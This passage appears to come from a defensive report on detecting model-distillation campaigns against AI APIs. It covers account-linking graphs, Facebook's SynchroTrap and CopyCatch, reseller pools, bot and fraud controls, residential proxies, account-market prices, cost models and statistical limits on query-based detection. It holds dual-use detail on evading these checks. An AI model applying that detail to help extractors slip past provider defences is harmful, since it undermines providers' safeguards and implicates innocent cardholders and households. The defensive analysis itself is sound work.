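| F | Card 5 (1) | Gmail (400,000) | None | Home line |

The home lines are all different. If every shared trait created an edge of equal weight, all six accounts would end up in one group, because A and F both use Gmail, A and B share a card, B and C share a template, and C, D and E share a network.

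With weights, A and B score 5.5 for the card, and B and C score 8.1, which is 3.7 for the e-mail service plus 4.4 for the template. C scores only 1.7 with either D or E, and A and F score 0.4. If the provider keeps edges with a weight of at least 5, it links A to B and B to C.

However, D and E are wrongly linked. They are two students on the same course, and the weights for their shared network, e-mail domain and template add up to 7.0. Adding the weights is correct only if unrelated accounts would share each trait independently of the others, but here the course explains all three. The provider should group such traits and count only the strongest in each group, which lowers the weight between D and E to 3.5 and removes the edge.

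To find the groups, a program starts with any account, adds every account linked to it, then every account linked to those, and continues until it finds no more. Each group is a "connected component" in graph theory. Starting from A, the program finds B and then C, although A and C have nothing in common. D, E and F each remain alone.

This chaining is useful against an operator who never reuses the same trait across the whole pool, but a single false edge could also merge two unrelated groups. If one pair in a billion received an edge by accident, 500 billion pairs would produce 500 false edges. A provider can reduce these false merges by requiring two independent traits for an edge, or by splitting a group whose halves are connected by a single edge.

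Closed accounts should stay in the graph because they can help link new accounts to a known operator. When Anthropic investigated the account behind a grant application for virus research, it found a randomly generated e-mail address created shortly before use, which would have been weak evidence alone. It also traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had used, which connected the new account to a known pool.

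Common control of accounts doesn't prove distillation. A, B and C could belong to three people at a small firm, two of whom share the company card. A provider can use the graph to decide which accounts' prompts to read together, but it has to read those prompts to learn what the group is doing.

### Accounts that act together

An operator can buy a separate card and e-mail address for every account more easily than it can make the accounts behave independently. Facebook used this in the early 2010s against spammers who ran thousands of accounts to upload photos, install apps and inflate the popularity of pages. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which links accounts by actions they take at about the same time.

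In one study, 450 accounts advertising diet pills uploaded photos in bursts and switched among a few network addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts spread their uploads over the week and over many addresses. The study suggests the reason may be economic, since spammers have a limited number of machines and their customers want a certain number of followers by a certain date.

SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time $T$ and a constraint object $C$, which is something the attacker can't vary freely. For photo uploads and logins, the object is the network address. For page likes, app installations and Instagram follows, it is the page, app or person that the spammer wants to promote. Actions by two users match if they involve the same object and fall within a time window, for example one hour:

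$$C_i = C_j \quad \text{and} \quad |T_i - T_j| \le T_{\text{sim}}$$

The similarity of two users is again a Jaccard similarity, between their sets of actions, with matching actions counted as shared. If one account uploads 20 photos from an address during a week, another uploads 25, and 15 of them match, the two accounts share 15 of 30 distinct actions, so their similarity is 0.5. SynchroTrap draws an edge between users whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected component as a group. Facebook then discards groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because its security team found that almost every account in the larger groups was malicious.

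Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair, so SynchroTrap compares only users who share an IP address or a target. It counts their matches each day and adds up the daily counts once a week. On 200 machines, the daily job took a few hours and the weekly job about 15 hours, so SynchroTrap could find a campaign that had been running for days but could not stop one in its first hour.

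In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security team checked random samples by hand to estimate its precision.

| Type of action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
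| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of these accounts, although Facebook had no earlier defence dedicated to app installations or photo uploads. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes or estimate how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. That number is hard to know when no other system finds those accounts either.

An attacker who knows about SynchroTrap can spread actions over more hours or more addresses. The study claims that this limits the damage even if the attacker has unlimited accounts, and gives an upper bound on how many accounts can use one address without detection. With $w$ time windows in the period, the bound is the binomial coefficient

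$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}$$

For a week of one-hour windows, $w$ is 168 and the bound is about $2 \times 10^{49}$ accounts per address, which is too high to offer any protection. The true maximum may be far lower, since the bound ignores most of the similarity threshold, but calculating it is an open mathematical problem. The better argument for SynchroTrap is that a spammer needs more time and addresses to spread actions out.

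#### CopyCatch and groups in lockstep

SynchroTrap built on a Facebook system that had gone into use earlier. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, looked only at page likes, which a user can give once per page. They defined a suspicious group as at least $n$ users and $m$ pages, where all the users liked each page $j$ at about the same time $t_j$. If $L_{ij}$ is the time when user $i$ liked page $j$, this means:

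$$|t_j - L_{ij}| \le \Delta t \quad \text{for every user } i \text{ and page } j \text{ in the group}$$

Each page has its own time window. Accounts that like one page together in January and another together in July still count as acting in lockstep, so an operator can't avoid detection by waiting between jobs. A looser version of the rule allows each account to miss some of the pages.

Finding such groups exactly is computationally infeasible in a large network, so CopyCatch searches from many starting points at once:

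1. Pick a like at random, and note its page and time.
2. Find the users who liked that page at about that time, and choose $m$ pages that many of them also liked close together.
3. Move each page's time window to the average time of the group's likes, and swap pages for others that more of the group liked in step.
4. Collect the users who fit the new pages and windows, and repeat the adjustment for a fixed number of rounds.

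Beutel and colleagues ran CopyCatch on up to 10.4 billion likes. They investigated 22 randomly chosen detected groups by hand and found that all 22 had obtained their likes by deceit. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong about one group in ten would still get all 22 right about 10% of the time. In a test on artificial data, CopyCatch flagged no innocent users and found nearly all the attackers in large planted attacks, but a single run often missed attacks that only just met the size threshold.

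CopyCatch also limits how fast a group can act, even if no member breaks a rule alone. In the paper's example, a group becomes suspicious when 20 accounts like the same five pages, each within a week. A spammer with 1,000 accounts can use them all on the first four pages. On every further page, only 19 accounts can act in the same week. For 100 pages, that allows 5,824 likes at once instead of 100,000. The calculation assumes the spammer uses as many accounts as possible on each page in turn. A better arrangement might allow more likes, but finding the best one is another open problem.

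### From likes to prompts

These methods don't transfer directly to extraction campaigns because those campaigns have no public target. A spammer's accounts must all like the paying customer's page, whereas a collector usually gains little by sending the same prompt from two accounts. The collector can give each account different tasks and, with proxies, a different network address.

Without a shared object, timing alone is nearly useless for linking small accounts. Suppose two unrelated accounts each send four requests at random times over 48 hours, and two requests match if they are within an hour of each other. The accounts will have about two thirds of a match on average by chance. Among a million accounts, many unrelated pairs would match on all four requests. Real customers match even more often because they work during the day and try new models when they come out.

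To link accounts, a provider needs a feature that the collector can't easily vary. One candidate is a rare prompt template, where a match would mean that two accounts used the same template within the same hour. Another is the coded block that an API returns in place of hidden reasoning. If one account receives a block and another sends it back, the block links those two accounts. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek returned such blocks in new sessions, but doesn't say whether they did so from other accounts.

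Busy accounts provide better timing evidence. If a program hands tasks to whichever account is free, the accounts start, pause and stop together. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek showed this pattern and also shared payment methods. The shared payment methods matter because timing alone can't distinguish a campaign from a company that spreads its own work over several keys, as Khilar's experiment with ten keys showed.

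Facebook's precision of 99% or more is also unlikely to carry over to API traffic. The users of 200 API accounts that send the same prompt may all have installed the same program, whereas there are few innocent reasons for 200 strangers to repeatedly like the same obscure pages in the same hour. The minimum group size would also need to be lowered, because Zhipu's pool of 273 accounts would only just have passed Facebook's threshold and a collector with a few dozen busy accounts would have fallen below it.

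### What a reseller does to the graph

Linking accounts works best when one operator uses them for one purpose. A proxy reseller's accounts carry requests from many customers, whose purposes may differ. According to CNAS, Chinese resellers, known as transfer stations, commonly run one of two free programs, One-API or New-API. These programs manage the credentials for many provider accounts, divide requests among the accounts and bill the customers. Their documentation describes them as systems for "key redistribution".

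A customer sends a request to the reseller's server using a key the reseller issued. The server picks an account from the pool, forwards the request under that account's name and passes the reply back. The next request may go through a different account. The provider therefore sees each customer's requests spread across many accounts and mixed with other customers' requests within each account.

Anthropic calls these pools "hydra clusters" because new accounts soon replace banned ones. It has not disclosed how much of the traffic in the network of more than 20,000 accounts was distillation. Suppose such a network sends a million requests a day, and a tenth of them come from a collector, mixed with other traffic. If the software spreads the requests evenly across 20,000 accounts, each account sends about 50 a day, about five of them for the collector.

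Graph linking could correctly group all 20,000 accounts under a single operator, but that operator is the reseller. Nine tenths of the traffic would come from people who only wanted help with code or a translation, and their prompts would make extraction harder to detect in any test of the group's combined prompts.

The provider then has to sort the requests by customer. It can pool the whole network's traffic and look for a template shared across accounts. In the example, a collector with one template sends 100,000 near-identical requests a day. How evenly these requests are spread across accounts can also help identify a collector. If they are distributed at random, with an average of five per account, only about 0.7% of the accounts, some 135, would receive none on a given day. Honest users of a popular tool would produce a much less even pattern, with many accounts sending nothing and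 some sending hundreds. If the reseller keeps each conversation on one account, the provider would have to count conversations instead of requests. This comparison also can't distinguish a collector from the reseller's other large customers, because the software spreads their requests in the same way.

CNAS argues that transfer stations can defeat most signals, because purchased credentials hide the customer's identity and ordinary traffic hides the customer's behaviour. It considers prompt content the exception, since the prompt has to reach the model. This seems right about identifying the collector but too pessimistic about finding the pool of accounts, since Anthropic found several pools using evidence that included shared payment methods and other metadata. But Anthropic could only report the pools it found, so its success is weak evidence of how many escape detection.

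#### Whose accounts, and whose traffic?

Per-account averages can also understate how busy a reseller's accounts are. The average of 56 exchanges per account in Moonshot's relay includes only the requests that Anthropic attributes to the relay. Moonshot reached Claude through a proxy network, so the same accounts may have carried many more requests for other customers. A limit on single accounts can therefore catch a careless reseller, such as the busy relay in the virus research case, even when it would miss each of the reseller's customers.

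Account totals are equally ambiguous when several labs share a pool of accounts, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did. If a provider assigned the whole pool to the first lab it identified, it would attribute the other labs' traffic to that lab. If it counted the pool once for each lab, it would report more accounts than exist. To identify the lab behind a request, the provider needs evidence about the request itself as well as the account.

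Some of a reseller's other customers can look much like collectors. Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that used reseller accounts to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas. The requests came from many throwaway accounts, and the prompts read like ordinary role-play. An investigator would have found linked accounts, high volume and a repeated structure, but the studio's purpose was to deceive the apps' users.

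Stolen credentials also bring innocent people into the group. Of the 22 groups that Beutel and colleagues examined, five consisted of fake accounts. Most of the others used real people's accounts, often through malicious browser extensions. A stolen API key likewise connects a legitimate company to a reseller's pool, and the company may not notice for some time. In an unrelated hacking case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used one stolen key for about three weeks.

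With SynchroTrap, Facebook cancelled only those actions of a detected account that matched the actions of other accounts in its group, rather than everything the account had done. An API provider could similarly block the requests that match the pool's traffic and warn the company that owns the key, without cutting off the company's own work.

Some legitimate services also pool customers. CNAS describes commercial "token mixers" such as OpenRouter, which give software developers one interface to many companies' models. These services can present their own credentials to the provider, so thousands of real users may share a single account. The graph then shows many users as one node, rather than one operator as many. Token mixers can also divide one user's requests among several providers. The service can identify which customer sent each request, but it has no obligation to tell the provider.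 If a collector runs routing software such as LiteLLM on its own machines, the provider has no such third party to ask.

#### How large are the pools?

There is little outside data on the reseller market. CNAS found that one seller of Claude access on a Chinese online marketplace had more than 50,000 transactions. Its analysts also used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for servers running One-API and New-API. A disproportionate number were in Hong Kong and Singapore compared with servers running similar free software, which the analysts take as a sign that resellers concentrate there.

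Neither finding shows how large a pool is. A transaction may be a small top-up or a month's access for a team, and one provider account can serve many buyers. A company can also install One-API to share keys among its own staff, so a server running it does not necessarily belong to a reseller. One reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses, which suggests that bans are common enough to plan for but not enough to ruin the business.

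An April 2026 White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". That is consistent with Anthropic's February figure of about 24,000, but the memo's figure may be based on it. To get a better estimate, someone would have to buy access from many resellers, send recognisable test prompts through each, and have a provider count the accounts that sent them.

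## What carries over from bot detection, anti-scraping and fraud control?

Online shops and social networks dealt with pools of disposable accounts long before anyone sold access to a language model. They use software to recognise automated visitors, limits to slow the bulk copying of pages (scraping), and checks on sign-ups and payments to keep out fraudsters. An API provider can buy much of this ready-made, but it was mostly designed for sites where honest visitors are human, reading a page is free, and fraudsters don't intend to pay. On an API, honest traffic also comes from programs, every request costs money, and the operator of an extraction campaign may pay every bill on time.

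### Recognising the client

When someone opens a protected website, a script in the page reads dozens of details about the browser, such as fonts, languages, number of processor cores and amount of memory. The script sends these details, which together are called a browser fingerprint, to an anti-bot service. The service compares them with the fingerprints of known bots and real users and returns a verdict within milliseconds.

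The connection provides a second fingerprint. To set up encryption, the client sends the server a list of the encryption methods and extensions it supports. Chrome's list differs from a Python script's, so the server can detect a script that identifies itself as Chrome. If the result is unclear, the website can issue a challenge, such as a picture puzzle (CAPTCHA) or a calculation that normally only a real browser would complete.

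In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two commercial anti-bot services, DataDome and BotD. They built a website, bought visits to it from 20 sellers of "realistic" bot traffic, and gave each seller a different secret address. Since nobody else knew the addresses, all 507,080 requests they recorded in autumn 2023 came from bots. DataDome missed 45% of them and BotD missed 53%, although the vendors advertise accuracies of 99% and 99.5%.

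These bots were harder to detect than most because their sellers promised customers that nobody would notice them. Operators of extraction campaigns also have good reason to pay for evasion, so the test is probably a better guide to their traffic than the advertised figures. DataDome and BotD often missed different bots. One seller got 75% of its requests past DataDome but only 10% past BotD, while the largest seller did better against BotD.

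Many of the bots had altered their fingerprints and ended up with combinations that no real device has, such as a phone model with the wrong screen size. Venugopalan and colleagues derived rules from these contradictions. The rules caught nearly half of the bot requests that DataDome and BotD had each missed. Adding them would still leave 23% of bot requests undetected with DataDome and 29% with BotD. The rules also flagged about 3% of real users' traffic.

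Very little of this works on API requests. A program that calls an API has no fonts or screen to report, and a CAPTCHA would stop honest customers' software. Tests for a human user make sense only where the provider expects one, mainly on the pages where people open accounts and enter payment details. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, operators buy premium subscriptions in bulk. These tests could help there too, although some subscriptions cover coding tools that send requests automatically.

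Checking requests for contradictions carries over. For example, a request may contain the identifying strings of a popular coding tool but offer a list of encryption methods that the tool never sends. Such a request may have passed through a reseller's relay, in which case the provider sees the relay's connection instead of the user's. Many companies also route their employees' requests through a gateway, which produces the same mismatch, so the mismatch is only a reason to look more closely.

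A sudden change in how an API key is used can reveal that it was stolen. If a company has used its key from one data centre for a year, and the key then appears on home connections with different software, theft is a more likely explanation than a change in the company's business.

### Limits on speed

A common way to limit requests is the token bucket. (These tokens have nothing to do with fragments of words.) Each customer has a bucket that holds up to $b$ tokens and refills at a rate of $r$ per minute. A request uses up one token, and the server refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In $t$ minutes, a customer can therefore send at most

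$$b + rt$$

requests. With a bucket of 100 and a refill of 60 a minute, that is 3,700 in an hour. Someone with $n$ buckets can send $n$ times as many.

A website that anyone can read without logging in has to limit requests per network address, so a scraper needs many addresses. An API provider can limit requests per account, so new addresses don't help and a campaign's operator needs more accounts. Alibaba's 850 exchanges per account on its busiest day average about one every 100 seconds, so a limit of 60 a minute per account would not have slowed it down.

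### Borrowed home connections

Scrapers get their IP addresses from residential proxy services. The scraper sends each request to the service's gateway, which passes it to a device in someone's home. That device contacts the website, so the request appears to come from an ordinary household. Depending on the plan, the gateway uses the same household for several minutes or a new one for every request.

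Mi, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Resident Evil*, bought access to five residential proxy services in 2017 and sent 62 million labelled requests through them to their own web servers, where they recorded the addresses the requests came from. They found 6.18 million addresses and classified 95% of them as residential. Only 2.2% were on any blocklist they checked. About 90% of the addresses relayed traffic for less than 15 minutes, so by the time a website blocks one, often only the household is still using it.

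A household may not know that its devices are part of a proxy network. Mi and colleagues identified the devices behind about 547,000 proxy addresses, and 43% were routers, cameras, printers and similar devices. Hackers had probably added some of these to the network. Google (2026) warns that these households can have their own traffic flagged or blocked. A developer with an infected television box could share an IP address with a collector's account.

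Blocklist coverage may have improved since 2017, but it is still poor. A commercial service that Venugopalan and colleagues tried recognised only 16% of their bots' addresses. The proxy networks have also grown. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* counted 53 million addresses in 55 days of early 2026, though its method differs from Mi and colleagues'.

#### Taking a network down

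In January 2026, Google took legal action to seize domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks (Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026)). In one week that month, Google saw more than 550 hacking groups use the network, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. An IPIDEA address was therefore a sign of abuse, but not specifically of distillation.

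According to measurements in *Symbiotic parasites*, by the network operator Lumen, IPIDEA was working again within hours, with about a third less traffic and a quarter fewer devices. The losses lasted for months, but by early July the network was larger than before.

Proxy companies recover quickly partly because they sell one another's capacity. Dutch police recently disrupted a service called ASOCKS, and its own network has stayed down since. But Lumen saw ASOCKS switch immediately to other companies' devices, and ASOCKS customers noticed almost no interruption. In July 2026, Google acted against NetNut, a network of at least two million devices. Google expected the same to happen and argued that lasting disruption would require acting against several connected companies at once.

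An extraction campaign needs proxies to make its accounts look unrelated and to hide which country they are in, but not to get around a limit on accounts. The proxies are cheap to use because text takes up little data. In 2017, one service charged $25 per gigabyte. If an exchange takes 40 kilobytes, a gigabyte carries 25,000 exchanges, and the proxy adds a tenth of a cent to each. Prices are probably lower now, since Lumen describes the large networks as selling traffic extremely cheaply.

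### Velocity rules and risk scores

Fraud teams use velocity rules, which count how often the same detail appears in a short time. A rule might hold a sign-up for review if more than three new accounts have used the same card in a day, or if more than ten have come from the same IP address in an hour. These rules are simple and catch careless operators, but an operator can stay under the limits by switching between virtual cards, disposable e-mail addresses and residential proxies.

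A provider can count something broader, such as all sign-ups with cards from the same issuer, identified by the cards' first digits. An operator who buys a thousand virtual cards may well get them from one issuer. But honest businesses use the same issuers, so the rule needs a high threshold or a second sign of abuse.

A risk score combines several weak signs. One common form adds up a weight for each sign and turns the total $z$ into a probability:

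$$P(\text{fraud}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In this invented example, $z$ starts at −5. A disposable e-mail address adds 2, a known proxy address 1.5, a virtual card 1, and a connection from outside the card's country 2.

| Customer | Signs | $z$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless fraudster | All four | 1.5 | 82% |
| Honest consultant | Known proxy address (a privacy service), virtual card | −2.5 | 8% |
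| Careful fraudster | Virtual card | −4 | 2% |

A provider might refuse the careless fraudster and ask the consultant for more proof of identity, while letting the careful fraudster straight through. Lumen found a real operator who worked like the careful fraudster, a seller of stolen cards in Vietnam who had left a working directory open on the internet. It held more than 2,000 card records and scripts for testing residential proxies. The scripts checked each address with IPQualityScore, a commercial risk-scoring service, and kept clean addresses in the United States, preferably in a particular state. A card thief can buy the same risk scores that a shop relies on and test addresses until one scores low.

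#### When the collector pays

A fraud team needs past cases with known outcomes to choose the weights. Card fraud provides these because the real cardholder eventually disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back. A collector who pays with valid cards leaves no such record, so a score trained on disputed payments would rate a large extraction campaign that pays on time as low risk. The provider has to retrain the score on accounts from campaigns it has confirmed, and it will have far fewer of those than a fraud team has disputed payments.

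Payment records still help the provider. Scraping a public website leaves no payment trail, but a paid API account is tied to a card, a bank or a company that pays the bill. Even a prepaid card has an issuer and a purchase date, which the provider can use to link accounts or ask the issuer about a suspicious batch of cards.

Tracing an account can also lead to the wrong person. If it was paid for with a stolen card, the payment details identify a cardholder who has no relationship with the provider. When someone uses a stolen API key, the risk score calculated at sign-up will be low because the customer who signed up was honest. Only a change in the account's usage can reveal the theft, so comparing usage over time is more valuable here than adding another check at registration.

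### Accounts by the thousand

Operators don't have to pass these checks themselves, because they can buy accounts from specialist merchants. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account, and merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day. Some sold accounts that were already months old, because Twitter needed stronger evidence to close an old account than a new one.

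The merchants registered 79% of the accounts from IP addresses that no other account in the sample had used. Velocity rules for larger blocks of addresses would have done little better than rules for single addresses, because the ten busiest blocks of 256 addresses accounted for only 3% of the addresses.

Thomas and colleagues built a classifier from registration data. It found several million suspected accounts, and Twitter disabled 95% of those registered by the merchants in the study. Twitter also suspended 90% of the accounts that the researchers bought immediately after the action, although the merchants hardly changed their prices and delivered as quickly as before. If only one account in ten works and the merchant doesn't replace the dead ones, a price of four cents amounts to 40 cents per usable account, so judging the action by list price alone would have made it look like a failure.

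#### What each check is worth

A provider can make accounts more expensive by asking for things that are hard to obtain in bulk. Cloudmark's *The Cost of Beating Automated Turing Tests* includes an old, undated price list that gives a rough idea of how much prices differ.

| What an operator has to obtain | Price per thousand |
|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHA | $1.39 |
| Yahoo or Hotmail address | $10 |
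| Phone number | $225 |
| Virtual credit card | $6,000 |
| Bank account | $13,000 |

The prices are out of date, but their order is still plausible. A hired worker can solve a CAPTCHA in a few seconds, while getting a payment card requires a bank or card company to accept a customer. By this list, asking for a card raised the price of an account far more than any test to check that the user is human could.

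Phone verification is only as strong as the cheapest way around it. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* found that merchants selling phone-verified Google accounts used free internet phone services to avoid paying for real numbers. The study links this, and a supply of short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, to a 30% to 40% fall in the price of such accounts. The fall lasted until Google penalised the phone companies that merchants abused most. Even then, the accounts were still affordable, at 8.5 to 50 cents each according to the study's slides.

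Phone checks are still cheap to pass in most places. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices, over a year, for a text-message code to verify a fake account. They ranged from 8 cents in Russia and 10 cents in Britain to 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and identity rules are strict. If a provider accepts numbers from every country, operators can pay the lowest of these prices. Success rates also varied by seller. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another.

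Identity checks should cost more to pass. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But account sellers have adapted to identity checks elsewhere. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that have apparently already passed China's real-name registration. Other sellers offer ready-made accounts for Amazon's cloud service, through which customers can use Claude.

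### What the defences add to the bill

None of these measures makes an extraction campaign impossible. They mostly make it more expensive, and a simple formula shows by how much. Let $p$ be what the operator pays the provider for an exchange, $q$ the cost of the proxy, $a$ the price of a working account, and $m$ the number of exchanges it carries before the provider closes it. The cost of one exchange is then

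$$C = p + q + \frac{a}{m}$$

The figures in the table are invented, and $q$ is 0.1 cents throughout.

| Situation | $p$ | $a$ | $m$ | Cost per exchange | Ten million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 cents | $2 | 1,000 | 3.3 cents | $330,000 |
| Accounts cost ten times as much | 3 cents | $20 | 1,000 | 5.1 cents | $510,000 |
| Provider closes accounts ten times sooner | 3 cents | $2 | 100 | 5.1 cents | $510,000 |
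| Both | 3 cents | $20 | 100 | 23.1 cents | $2,310,000 |
| Starting point with stolen cards | 0 | $2 | 1,000 | 0.3 cents | $30,000 |

Raising the price of an account tenfold raises the operator's bill by only about half, because the operator spreads that price over a thousand exchanges. Closing accounts ten times sooner has the same effect. Together the two measures multiply the bill by seven. Strict sign-up checks, which make replacement accounts more expensive, are therefore worth much more to a provider that also finds bad accounts quickly, and vice versa.

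This costs honest customers little as long as the provider doesn't ban them by mistake. A company goes through a tedious identity check once and then uses the account for years, but an operator whose accounts each last for 100 exchanges has to pay for 100,000 of them to collect ten million replies.

Payment fraud matters more to extraction than the price of an account might suggest, as the last row of the table shows. Using stolen cards cuts the operator's bill by about 90%, and the provider or the cardholder pays the difference. In this example, blocking stolen cards would raise the operator's costs more than making every account ten times as expensive.

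Subscriptions can also push $p$ down, because the fee stays the same however much the customer uses. Here a speed limit does have an economic effect, even if it detects nothing. If a subscription costs $100 a month and allows at most 10,000 exchanges, an operator who pays for it spends at least one cent per exchange.

Whether a higher price deters anyone depends on what the replies are worth. At 23 cents a reply, a detailed solution to a programming problem is still much cheaper than one written by an engineer, so a well-funded developer might pay. People collecting only a small number of replies are even harder to deter. The 3,000 question-and-answer pairs in the small-model experiment that Khilar cites would cost $99 at the table's starting point and $693 with both measures.

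## Can extraction that uses ordinary queries be detected at all?

Checks on accounts and payments matter most when a campaign can't be detected from its queries. A collector can try to hide a campaign by sending only requests that an honest customer might just as easily have sent. The more closely the collector's traffic matches honest traffic, the harder it is to tell them apart, and there is an exact statistical limit on how well any detector can do so using only the queries.

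### The limit for any detector

Suppose honest customers' queries follow a probability distribution $P$ and a collector's queries follow a distribution $Q$. A detector receives a stream of $n$ queries and either flags it or doesn't, so any detector, however complicated, amounts to a list $A$ of the streams it flags. The detection rate is the probability that a collector's stream is on the list, and the false positive rate is the probability that an honest stream is. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the two rates are equal. A detector that flags 1% of honest streams then catches 1% of collectors, which is no better than flagging accounts at random.

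If the distributions differ, the gap between the two rates can be at most the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap that any list could produce:

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P^n, Q^n) = \max_A \left|Q^n(A) - P^n(A)\right|$$

Here $P^n$ and $Q^n$ describe whole streams of $n$ queries. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is hard to calculate for long streams, but a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits it by means of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

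$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

This is the average evidence that one of the collector's queries provides against the collector. For independent queries the evidence adds up, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^n,Q^n) \le \sqrt{\frac{n \cdot \mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

With a divergence of 0.0001 per query, the limit for 200 queries is 0.1, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of collectors. For 20,000 queries the formula gives 1, a limit that every detector satisfies. Detection is then no longer ruled out, though it isn't guaranteed.

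In an invented example, honest customers ask for a table in 10% of their prompts and the collector in about 10.4%. The prompts are otherwise alike, so the divergence is roughly 0.0001. The best detector counts the requests for tables. In 200 prompts, an honest customer makes 20 such requests on average and the collector 21, but chance typically moves the count by about four. In the next table, "advantage" means the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

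| Queries in the stream | Limit on the advantage | Best advantage in the example | Collectors caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 4.5% |
| 20,000 | None | 0.68 | 37% |
| 100,000 | None | 0.97 | 98% |

A collector with 100 accounts that send 200 queries each is therefore almost invisible to a monitor that checks single accounts. A provider that pools all 100 accounts has a fair chance of detecting the collector, but it first needs some other reason to connect them. Innocent traffic in the pool makes detection much harder, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the collector's share of the queries. If that share is only a tenth, the provider needs about 100 times as many pooled queries for the same detection rate, or two million instead of 20,000.

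#### When queries depend on each other

The square-root formula assumes that queries are independent and that all honest customers draw theirs from the same distribution. Neither assumption holds for real traffic, because someone who asks for one table will probably ask for more, and some companies request only tables. In 20,000 independent honest prompts, the number of tables would vary by about 42 by chance, so the collector's surplus of about 85 would be noticeable. But if honest groups of accounts differ from one another by several hundred tables, that surplus would not stand out.

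Dependence between queries can also help the provider. An honest customer often stays with one subject for an hour, whereas a collector might copy the right mix of queries but send them in random order. The sequence would then look unusual even though each query looked ordinary. The first inequality still holds as long as $P^n$ and $Q^n$ describe complete sequences.

The calculation also favors the provider because it assumes the best possible detector, which requires exact knowledge of both distributions. A real provider has only an estimate of honest traffic, and it usually has to catch a collector before it learns what their queries look like.

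### Ordinary photographs

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. PRADA and similar monitors looked for inputs manufactured by an attacker, but Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed in *Knockoff Nets* that an attacker doesn't need such inputs. Their attacker doesn't know how the classifier works, which pictures it was trained on, or even what its output classes mean. The attacker sends it random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million, and trains a copy to reproduce the probabilities it returns. Orekondy and colleagues reported that a reasonable copy of an image analysis API could cost as little as $30.

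They also tried an attacker who learns which categories of photograph to send. This attacker favours categories that the classifier labels confidently, since those pictures probably resemble its training data. In some settings this reduced the number of queries needed. It presumably also makes the attack harder to detect, because the queries become more like the pictures that honest customers send.

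Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. To detect it, they trained a second classifier to distinguish the owner's training pictures from 90,000 other ImageNet photographs. This detector classifies each incoming picture separately. Only its last layer needs training, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

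| What the original classifies | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Attacker's pictures flagged | Honest pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 44% |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 7% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 1% |
| Road signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 1% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 4% |

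The detector did about as well on photographs from a collection not used in its training. Because it keeps no record of customers, an attacker gains nothing by spreading the pictures over many accounts.

The detector worked badly for the 256 kinds of object because ImageNet contains many of the same things. Atli and colleagues consider it unsuitable there, which is right if the provider has to judge every picture alone. But it flagged attackers' pictures 19 percentage points more often than honest users', which is a large gap for a single query. If the provider counted flags over 100 pictures from each account, an honest account would average 44 and an attacker 63. Assuming the pictures were independent, a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% would catch about 94% of attackers. The provider would need to keep a record for each account, though, and an attacker could still evade detection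 by spreading queries over many small accounts.

An attacker may also have pictures like those honest users send, such as real photographs of road signs. Atli and colleagues argue that their detector, like every method that looks for unfamiliar inputs, would then do no better than guessing. They did not test this experimentally, but it follows from the statistical limit if the attacker's pictures have the same distribution as the honest ones. They consider such attackers realistic because public datasets, search engines and data vendors offer pictures from almost any field. They conclude that a strong but realistic attacker can copy a complex classifier without being detected.

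### Disguising unusual queries

Some models are hard to copy from ordinary inputs, so the attacker has to send unusual queries. Cryptographers have studied whether such queries can be made to look random. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) is motivated by the example of a biologist whose experiments anyone can watch. She wants to find out which features of a molecule make it bind to a protein, without onlookers learning the answer or which features she suspects.

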